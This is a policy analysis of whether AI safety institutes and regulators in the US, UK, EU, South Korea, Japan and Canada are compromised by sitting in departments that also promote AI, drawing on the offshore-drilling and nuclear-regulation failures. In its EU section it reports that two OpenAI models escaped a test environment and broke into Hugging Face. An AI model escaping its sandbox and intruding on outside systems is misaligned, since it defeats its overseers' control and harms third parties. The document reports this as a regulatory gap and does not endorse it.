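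On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). According to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), the White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date.

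#### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing," according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies complied.

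The first deadlines were set on December 3, when six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Because the companies choose the auditors, the accord resembles the FAA's use of Boeing employees, except that Congress gave the FAA legal power over Boeing's aircraft. The White House runs the accord, so it does not rely on Commerce, but the president also wants American companies to lead the world in AI.

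### Whether the June halt counts against the conflict theory

Commerce halted one of an American AI company's most advanced products three days after its launch. MMS rarely acted that quickly, and NISA let TEPCO set its own timetable for a major safety upgrade at Fukushima. Critics of dual mandates expect a department that promotes an industry to be slow to stop a profitable product. The halt is evidence against the simplest form of their theory, that such a department won't stop anything.

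But it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. A department willing to halt a product from a company in disfavor might not do the same to a favored one.

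This suspicion is somewhat weaker because the government also asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, to delay a broad release. But that was a request, whereas Anthropic received an order threatening criminal penalties. It is hard to know whether the difference came from politics, the risks of the models or Anthropic having already released its product.

Commerce acted to keep technology from foreign military intelligence, which is BIS's normal work, so the halt doesn't show that the department would stop a model because it might endanger Americans through an accident. Promotion seems to have influenced how the halt ended. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

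#### A halt without a clear rule

Commerce used wide discretion in its June action, with few rules to guide it. Lutnick invoked a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation on military intelligence. Reuters cited an export control expert who said the department had never used that power under the 2018 law before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide license requirement covering every foreign person.

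The legal doubt is mainly about what counts as an export. Fable's users send it questions over the internet and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked it.

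The best available argument for treating access to a model as an export is that a foreign laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may eventually transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument because export rules don't treat the mere possibility of such copying as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued the government on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond the law.

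Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had needed to approve the letter. A normal license application would have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. He also said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). His statement undercuts the claim that the process is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, says the result is effectively a licensing system.

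Discretion lets the government act quickly when the danger is urgent, whereas Congress could take years to write a rule. Mayer Brown accepts that these models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. The Center for American Progress also acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic's own *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

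Commerce published no threshold for AI models, so nobody outside the government can tell a justified halt from an unfair one, or notice when officials choose not to act. A company with a similar jailbreak could face a halt, a friendly request or nothing. By contrast, when Japan's NRA made the Sendai 1 reactor shut down, its owner had missed a published deadline that applied to other plants too. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

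### Interference with CAISI

The most direct evidence of interference concerns CAISI's leadership and publications. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of the company. Burns would have been testing his former employer's models, which may have been a legitimate concern, but the government could have kept him out of those tests instead. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has run the center since.

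In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A short pause could be sensible, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers might help attackers. But the White House finished the framework in August, and in November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

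That description is too broad. The news list on the center's NIST website includes an item on a Chinese model released in August and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. It matters more whether the center can publish critical findings about American models. If it can report only on Chinese ones, its publications will be more useful for promoting American AI than for informing the public about American AI's risks.

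ABC News, citing two unnamed former officials, also reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or soften the center's findings to please the industry. Supporters think the center could gain influence and money from being closer to the president. There is no public evidence that either has happened, or that any official has rewritten a CAISI test result.

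It is unclear what happened to the center's findings on Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline but had little influence on the decision. Kessler told Congress that the government had evaluated the risks itself, and he named CAISI when lawmakers asked who did the analysis. But Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

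These accounts could all be true. The researchers may have thought the safeguards were strong while Lutnick still considered the remaining risk too high, or they may have reached their view after his letter. A published test report would settle much of this. Without one, Commerce can rely on the center's reputation and Anthropic can cite the center's approval, but nobody else can check what the center found.

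Most of the documented pressure came from the White House rather than from the export promoters inside Commerce. Moving CAISI to another department would not by itself protect it from the president, just as separation from promotion has not protected the NRC since 2025. Keeping CAISI in Commerce still creates a risk, because Lutnick receives its warnings while trying to sell the same technology abroad. That risk is inferred from the structure, and no public case is known in which it changed a finding.

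### The British technology department

Britain's technology department has a similar mix of roles. It is responsible for the government's AI growth plan, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The plan made 50 recommendations, including far more public computing power and special zones for data centers, and the government agreed to take all of them forward. One called for regulators to publish a yearly report on how they had enabled AI-driven growth. The plan also recommended continued support for AISI, so it evidently treated testing as part of a growth strategy.

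The department also negotiates with AI companies. It signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The OpenAI agreement covered possible investment in British data centers and sharing technical information with AISI. The technology secretary therefore wants money and jobs from the same companies whose models AISI tests.

The department is also responsible for AI legislation. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise when Parliament opened. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill to set those rules.

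#### The change of name

Britain founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

The government announced the new name together with the Anthropic agreement, under a headline about tackling security risks "to unleash growth." Officials plainly linked testing to promotion, and a minister decided on his own authority what the institute would leave out. But narrowing what the institute studies is different from suppressing what it finds. A small body has to choose its subjects, and there is a reasonable case for putting the deadliest risks first.

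#### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI tests models before and after release, looks for ways around their safeguards and advises the government. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, require a change or stop a release. Companies decide whether to grant access and remain responsible for what they put on the market.

No statute protects AISI either. The technology secretary can change its mission, as Kyle did, and the government can cut its budget or close it without legislation. AISI's findings are not binding, so the government can ignore them without a minister having to overrule them.

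AISI nevertheless seems more influential than CAISI. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. This gave AISI a way to reach the prime minister without going through the technology secretary, but it depended on her holding both jobs.

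The institute publishes research and some of its test results. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart released joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It withholds some details for security or commercial reasons, so the public also learns about its work from the documents that companies issue with new models. According to Transformer, the documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is good evidence that AISI does useful work, but weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing, since companies decide what to include and CAISI was under orders not to publish its own reports.

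Publishing through companies also has a weakness. A company that has fixed a problem has good reason to thank AISI for finding it, but less reason to describe a warning it ignored. Anthropic says AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This is an example of cooperation working well, but it doesn't show what AISI could do if a company refused to cooperate.

AISI also depends on the US government for access to American models. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person, which on its face would include British testers. Another open question Conner listed is whether the secret American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A British law could require companies to give AISI access as a condition of selling in Britain, but it could not make the US government grant an export license.

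There is no known case of a British minister changing or suppressing an AISI finding, but the inferred risk is considerable. A test result that embarrassed a company during an investment negotiation would create a problem for the minister who controls AISI's budget, and officials could quietly delay a report or give the next test a lower priority. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, just as they were unlikely to notice what NISA had failed to ask of TEPCO.

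#### The call for a bill

In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). On November 30 his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human control of AI, including independent checks.

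The government's order of priorities has some logic, because most of the companies with the best models are American, and a strict British law might lead them to delay releases in Britain without making the models safer elsewhere. But Britain already has a testing institute, AISI, that would benefit from legal powers, and an international agreement on principles would not provide them. Britain would not have to wait for other countries to agree on wider rules before passing a law that only secured AISI's existence and its access to models.

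The department's wish for investment could explain the delay, but the public record does not establish that it did. Governments also postpone technical bills because they lack parliamentary time or can't agree on what to regulate. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to the same announcement. A dispute between the department's growth and safety duties could then go to several ministers instead of ending with the technology secretary.

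### The case for leaving the institutes where they are

Supporters of the present arrangement emphasize the access it gives testers to AI models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that CAISI was already testing models before release without any new law. Companies might be more open with a body that can't punish them, and a department with good industry contacts can arrange a test quickly. The think tank also warned that a legal power to block releases would eventually become a political tool.

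The June events weakened this argument. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable with the government, which then approved its release. If that is true, voluntary cooperation gave Anthropic little protection three days later. Other companies may still cooperate, but now partly because they fear what Commerce could do. The government has gained some of a regulator's power to threaten companies, without the published standards and rights of appeal that normally limit that power.

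The risk of losing staff is a stronger argument against a move. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, and Transformer describes the center's technical staff as among the best in Washington. A move could distract or drive away people who are hard to replace. But because so few people have these skills, the institutes also depend on the companies. After the June dispute, Anthropic offered the government computing power for tests and technical staff to work alongside evaluators. In October, the company Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Such help may improve the tests, but NISA's experience with staff on loan from power companies is a reason for the government to keep enough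 experts of its own to question the help it receives.

Testers may also need security clearances, because they may need classified information to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as its interim director in September 2025. But the need for classified information is a reason for close ties with intelligence agencies, not with a department for business or technology. The June order put its classified tests under the NSA, which suggests that Commerce is not essential to that work.

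American lawmakers are divided over whether to strengthen CAISI where it is or move it. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would keep CAISI inside NIST, under the commerce secretary (House Science Committee, 2026). It would also allow the center up to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST, Transformer reports. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but the secretary could still direct it.

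Because the Commerce Department's mission is economic growth, some lawmakers have privately discussed moving the US institute to the Energy, War or State department. Each has useful expertise but also its own interest in AI. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department buys their models.

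## AI laws run by the bodies that promote AI in the EU, South Korea, Japan and Canada

CAISI and AISI have no legal power over AI companies, but the European Union and South Korea have passed binding AI laws and put bodies that also promote AI in charge of enforcing them. Japan's AI law carries no penalties, and Canada's bill lapsed before Parliament passed it.

| | Body in charge | Its work to promote AI | Powers over companies | Position in late 2026 |
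|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office, inside the European Commission | Supports AI start-ups and wider use of AI | Tests, orders, large fines | Enforcing since August 2026 |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Funds AI research, data and models | Investigations, orders, small fines | In force, with a grace period on fines |
| Japan | Cabinet Office, with two ministries | Plans national AI development | Guidance only | In force |
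| Canada | Industry department | Funds computing power and AI companies | Audits, orders and fines, had the bill passed | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in January 2024, shortly before the AI Act became law. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the Commission's technology department, DG CONNECT. The Office must enforce the AI Act and also "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" that help the EU economy grow. Its operating money comes from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology.

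The Office therefore has a dual mandate. DG CONNECT also works on the Commission's AI investment drive, which aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is responsible for both promotion and enforcement.

Virkkunen does not think these jobs conflict. She argues that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). This is plausible for many rules, since people may avoid technology they think is dangerous. The argument is less helpful when a model is already popular and the Office has to decide whether to restrict it.

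#### What the AI Office can order

The Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document how they trained these models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious dangers, and report serious incidents.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce them by a year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model and order a company to fix problems (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover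 could be fined up to €600 million.

On August 24 the Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, says he found the Office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have prepared. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could be valuable, as a tip-off was at Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant. But requests for information are an early step and don't show how the Office would treat a company that refused to fix a dangerous model.

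#### The simplification package

In November 2025, before the AI Act had fully taken effect, the Commission proposed amending it. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was published on July 24, 2026 and became law three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems used in areas such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The law's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. This explanation is reasonable, because companies can't follow standards that haven't been written. But fears about European competitiveness also slowed the Act, according to New York Times reporting that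 Uuk summarizes. The Commission, which enforces the Act and wants European AI companies to grow, proposed the delay.

The same package gave the AI Office more to enforce. The Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. In both cases, it can inspect companies' premises and impose fines. When national authorities ask it to act, it should tell them within four months whether it will.

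The Office may also run a "regulatory sandbox," a program in which companies develop and test new AI under official supervision before selling it. Smaller companies get priority, and one purpose is to get products to market faster. Regulators can learn about a technology early through a sandbox, which is one of the better arguments for combining promotion and safety regulation. But an official who has spent months helping a company prepare a product may find it harder to judge that product afterward. The Office could reduce this problem by having different staff help companies and judge their products.

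The European Parliament and Council also required the Commission to give the Office "adequate resources," but left the amount to the normal budget process. The Office had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Some of the others work on legal compliance, so the figures don't show that more staff work on promotion than on regulation.

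#### Signs of a conflict

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company's blog post, Gao reports. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. The incident is better evidence of a gap in the law than of a regulator protecting an industry, because the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet started and the Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before it releases a model.

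There is no documented case of the AI Office dropping or softening action against a model to promote AI. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found no evidence as of March that the Commission had wrongly enforced any of its three main digital laws. It also noted that inaction is hard to prove, because outsiders rarely know enough to say which investigations the Commission should have opened.

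There is clearer evidence of pressure over trade. In 2025 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google because he feared it would upset a trade truce with the United States (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*). That case involved a different law and a different department, but the same commissioners are ultimately responsible for decisions on AI models. The pressure doesn't always work, since the Commission has also fined Google €890 million while new US tariffs were looming.

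The Commission has also faced a personal conflict of interest involving its envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who sat on boards at C3.ai and Google Cloud. He agreed to suspend those roles until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Suspending board roles can address one adviser's conflict, but not the conflict within an office whose legal duties include promoting AI.

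#### Proposals for a separate agency

During the European Parliament's debate on the AI Act, some members proposed an AI office that would be independent but accountable to Parliament and national governments. Conservatives had opposed a full agency because of its cost, according to PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook*. The final law left enforcement with the Commission.

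Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office, and the analyst Maria Koomen revived the idea in 2026. They object that the Commission writes digital laws, enforces them, evaluates them and negotiates with foreign governments that want them relaxed. They propose starting with a forum for cooperation between regulators, then creating a Digital Enforcement Agency, and finally changing the EU treaties to make the agency fully independent. Bertuzzi notes that national governments have resisted paying for such a body or giving up powers to it.

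Bruegel used a simple game theory model to show how independence could help against foreign threats. In the model, the EU gains *B* by enforcing a rule against an American company, and the United States loses *L*. If the United States responds with a tariff, the resulting trade war costs the EU *D*ₑ and the United States *D*ᵤ, where *D*ₑ is greater than *B*.

Suppose *B* is 3, *L* is 2, *D*ₑ is 5 and *D*ᵤ is 4. If a tariff is certain to follow, the Commission gets 3 − 5 = −2 from enforcing the rule and zero from doing nothing, so it does nothing. Now suppose an independent agency will enforce the rule whatever happens. The United States gets −2 if it accepts this and −2 − 4 = −6 if it imposes the tariff, so the threat is no longer worth carrying out.

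The result depends on the United States believing that a tariff can't change anything. But the European Parliament and national governments could still rewrite the law, as they did in July 2026, even if the agency were independent. The United States could therefore still find it worthwhile to impose a tariff to make them do so, and the EU would then face a trade war despite the agency's independence.

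Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) argued that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. The think tank's 2026 paper was more cautious, recommending an independent agency for the EU's online platform law but not yet for the AI Act. AI rules are still changing quickly, and the Commission would lose the experts it needs to revise them. The EU's courts also restrict how much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency, although they have relaxed this restriction since 2014.

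The research Bruegel reviewed gives some support for making regulators independent. One study of competition authorities in 30 countries found that those with more formal independence had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Other research found that the benefit disappeared when governments kept political control in practice. The AI Act requires an assessment in 2029 of whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency.

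#### A stricter rule for national authorities

Each EU country must also choose authorities to enforce the parts of the Act that the AI Office does not cover. Under *Article 70* (European Commission), these authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias." That article does not apply to the AI Office. The EU treaties require the Commission to be independent of national governments, but they don't require it to separate its own regulators from its promoters.

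Even the national duty leaves governments much freedom, as the nuclear safety convention does. Ireland planned to put its AI office inside its enterprise department. The department's junior minister for AI was also the minister for trade promotion, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*. Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told a parliamentary committee the office should have its own budget and commissioner. In June 2026 the committee recommended a stand-alone state agency, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026).

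Many other governments had not yet begun to debate independence. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their main contact.

### South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, on December 26, 2024, and the law took effect on January 22, 2026. According to OECD (2026), it supports the AI industry with research, data infrastructure and help for small companies, and sets safety and transparency duties. Companies that develop or use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could seriously affect people's lives or rights, must assess its risks and take safety measures.

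South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT administers both the promotion and the safety parts of the law. It drafted the decree that defines which systems count as high-impact, and it can investigate companies and order them to correct violations. In August 2025 it chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG's AI laboratory, to build national AI models with public support. If one of those models failed to meet the safety rules, the ministry would have to act against a project it had selected and helped fund.

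The law also called for an AI safety institute, which the government had already opened in November 2024 inside a state research institute that develops AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the country's other preparations in 2025 insufficient.

The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry that promotes AI said it would wait at least a year before imposing any. Companies have good reason to ask for time to adjust to a new law with unfamiliar definitions, and the EU also gave its model developers a year. But the EU wrote that year into its law, while the South Korean ministry decided on the grace period itself and can extend it.

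When the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and said the definition of high-risk AI was too narrow. Companies complained that the rules would hurt their competitiveness, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* notes that, unlike the EU, South Korea banned no uses of AI and set comparatively low penalties.

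In April 2025 the science minister reaffirmed that the government wanted to keep regulation to a minimum, according to the International Trade Administration (2025), a US government agency. This is evidence that the ministry wanted light regulation, but not that its promotion staff overruled anyone responsible for safety. Elected politicians wanted much the same thing. Both main parties backed the Act, and only civil society groups criticized it, according to APC, an international network of such groups. A separate safety ministry would have had to enforce the same lenient law, though it might have written a stricter decree and set a shorter grace period.

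Some critics think the combined law is too strict. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favors technological innovation, praised the coordinated strategy and investment but argued that the regulatory part covered too many ordinary tools and required too much paperwork. The ministry has since begun an early review of the Act with industry, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. It will hear both complaints while also wanting its national AI projects to succeed.

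South Korea has a separate regulator for one part of AI, its data protection commission. In February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot in the country on the commission's advice. This shows a body outside the science ministry could act quickly, but the case involved privacy law and a foreign company that the government had no interest in promoting.

### Japan

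Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion law on May 28, 2025. The official outline on Japanese Law Translation gives two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many citizens were worried about it. The law created an AI Strategic Headquarters to plan AI research and use. The prime minister chairs it, and the whole cabinet belongs to it. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, does its staff work.

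Japan's government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people and give companies guidance, but the law has no fines and gives nobody the power to stop a model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the government avoided strict rules because it wants Japan to be the world's "most AI-friendly country." Under this arrangement, conflicts between growth and safety can reach the full cabinet, which METI's nuclear regulators could not count on. But the headquarters exists to promote AI, and no minister in it has the separate job of regulating AI safety.

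METI, the industry ministry that housed NISA, still has an important role in AI safety. It writes voluntary guidelines for businesses with the communications ministry. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, the latest version, from March 31, 2026, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to a timeline by CSIS (2025), a US think tank. METI oversees that agency, so the government placed AI testing under METI less than twelve years after moving nuclear safety regulation out of the ministry.

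Unlike NISA, the AI institute has no power over what companies release. It writes testing guides and works with METI and several other ministries. As with CAISI and AISI, any pressure to promote AI would probably affect what it studies and publishes, but no case of interference is publicly known.

Staffing is a closer parallel with NISA. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* found that only METI and the communications ministry had any expertise in AI, and that the Cabinet Office borrowed staff for short periods, mostly from those two. The nuclear regulator's return rule doesn't cover these officials, and extending it to them could deprive the Cabinet Office of much of the little AI expertise it has.

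Japan's AI law does not separate promotion from safety regulation, whether or not lawmakers discussed the lesson of NISA. They may have seen little need for separation, since the law created no safety regulator to make independent. The question will be harder to avoid if Japan later adopts binding rules. The institute would be an obvious candidate to enforce them, and it has a goal of 200 staff, according to TIMEWELL. Moving it away from METI would be easier while it is still small.

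### Canada

Canada's government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Besides new privacy rules, it contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The industry minister would have written most of the detailed rules and enforced them, with help from an AI and data commissioner inside the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED).

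ISED is also responsible for helping Canada's AI industry grow. In April 2024, while a parliamentary committee was still studying the bill, the government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including about C$2 billion for computing power and C$5.1 million for the commissioner's office. The ratio of about 400 to 1 gives an idea of how small the regulator would have been beside the computing program in the same department, but it is a poor measure of the government's priorities because computers cost far more than inspectors.

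#### The argument in committee

Ana Brandusescu, who studies AI governance at McGill University, objected to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) both promoting and regulating AI with no independent oversight. On December 7, 2023, she told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that this arrangement was "prone to regulatory capture," and she cited nuclear regulators as a warning about such dual roles. She wanted several departments to write a new bill together, outside ISED.

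Her comparison was apt, but she also said that an agency with both roles would inevitably favor commercial interests. Carrigan's findings on US agencies with mixed roles don't support a claim that strong.

Other witnesses focused on the minister's power over the commissioner. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, said the minister would appoint the commissioner and could dismiss them at will, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Sam Andrey, of a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, described the planned regulator as "deeply embedded within the department," in testimony on the same site. He suggested having Parliament appoint the commissioner or giving the work to Canada's existing privacy commissioner, though he noted that AI's risks go beyond privacy. At a minimum, he wanted the cabinet to make the appointment. This was the weakest of his options,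 because the industry minister sits in the cabinet, but it would have brought some rules and accountability.

Another witness told Canada's House of Commons that independence was especially important because the bill left so much to later regulations. Parliament would not have debated those regulations as it debates a law, and the minister who wrote them would also have enforced them. This was perhaps the best argument against the bill's design, because it did not assume bad faith by anyone at ISED. A *Joint letter of concern* to the minister called it inappropriate for AI regulation to fall entirely under ISED.

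#### The government's reply

In a paper explaining the bill, the government said it had chosen to make the commissioner a departmental official after considering the law's aims. It argued that writing the commissioner's role into the law would separate the job from ISED's other activities. In practice, the separation would have been between units within ISED, and the minister would still have settled any dispute between them.

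In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed a long list of amendments. They clarified and strengthened the commissioner's powers but did not make the commissioner independent of the department, so the commissioner could still have lost the job for pursuing problems.

The government also defended the way it had prepared the bill. Ryan Turnbull, a member of the governing Liberal Party, said that the AI part had gone through more than 300 consultations, according to openparliament.ca. But at Brandusescu's hearing, a committee member said the consultations had taken place after the minister introduced the bill, and counted 216 with big business and 28 with academics. The *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* from OpenMedia, a digital rights group, added that the government had held no meaningful consultation with First Nations.

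These figures are the closest thing to documented evidence of a conflict in the Canadian record. An industry department that deals with companies every day will find them easier to consult than people whom AI might harm. But companies would also have had to follow the new rules, so any department would have needed to talk to many of them. The figures also can't show whose advice changed the bill.

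The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. The committee had not finished its work, so lawmakers never settled the dispute over the commissioner's independence.

#### After the bill

Evan Solomon became Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025. Soon afterward, he said that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits, and that he would not bring back the old bill as a whole. His comments left open who would enforce any new safety rules.

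In the new parliament, one member asked witnesses how Canada could protect AI oversight from political cycles now that it had a minister for AI, according to openparliament.ca. An ISED official answered when a Senate of Canada committee asked about progress on plans for AI legislation. The department also houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024.

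## How far the offshore and nuclear conflict applies to AI

MMS and NISA had legal power over the companies they regulated, and both answered to superiors who wanted those companies to produce more. The government bodies that test or supervise AI also answer to superiors who want the industry to grow, but not all of them have legal power over it. The British column ends in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the technology department.

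| | MMS | NISA | US Commerce Department | British technology department | EU AI Office | South Korea's science ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can overrule safety staff | Regional director, agency director, interior secretary | METI minister | Commerce secretary | Technology secretary | European Commission | Science minister |
| Promotion goals | Leasing, with awards for some staff who met approval deadlines | None of its own, but METI planned more nuclear power | AI exports | A national AI growth plan | Faster development and use of AI | National AI models |
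| Revenue from the industry | About $13 billion a year | None known | No known royalties on AI models | None known | None known | None known |
| Power to stop an activity | Yes | Yes, through the minister | None at CAISI; the secretary's power is disputed | None at AISI | Yes, since August 2026 | Can order companies to correct violations |
| Dependence on company expertise | High | High | High; tests need companies' consent | High; tests need companies' consent | Companies document and test their own models | Unclear |
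| Staff movement | One inspector sought a job at a company he inspected | Officials rotated through METI; some retired into the industry | Some CAISI experts came from AI companies | AISI's interim director came from an intelligence agency | Unclear | Unclear |
| Duty to publish safety findings | Unclear | Unclear | None known; officials paused CAISI's reports | None known; AISI publishes some results | Unclear | Unclear |

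In every column of the table, someone responsible for promotion can overrule the safety staff. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether this had happened with AI, because no known law makes CAISI or AISI publish what its testers find. A minister could set aside a warning without leaving a public record.

Britain's reorganization moved AISI from one department that promotes AI to another, though the new one is closer to the prime minister. Burnham transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the public sector, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A new AI Taskforce there is meant to "unlock growth and prosperity across the country," according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who leads the taskforce, also has a post in the business department.

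### Which pressures carry over to AI

Revenue is the weakest parallel. Royalties distracted the directors of MMS from safety, but the AI bodies have no known royalties. MMS staff could also earn awards for approving permits on time, while CAISI and AISI don't issue permits.

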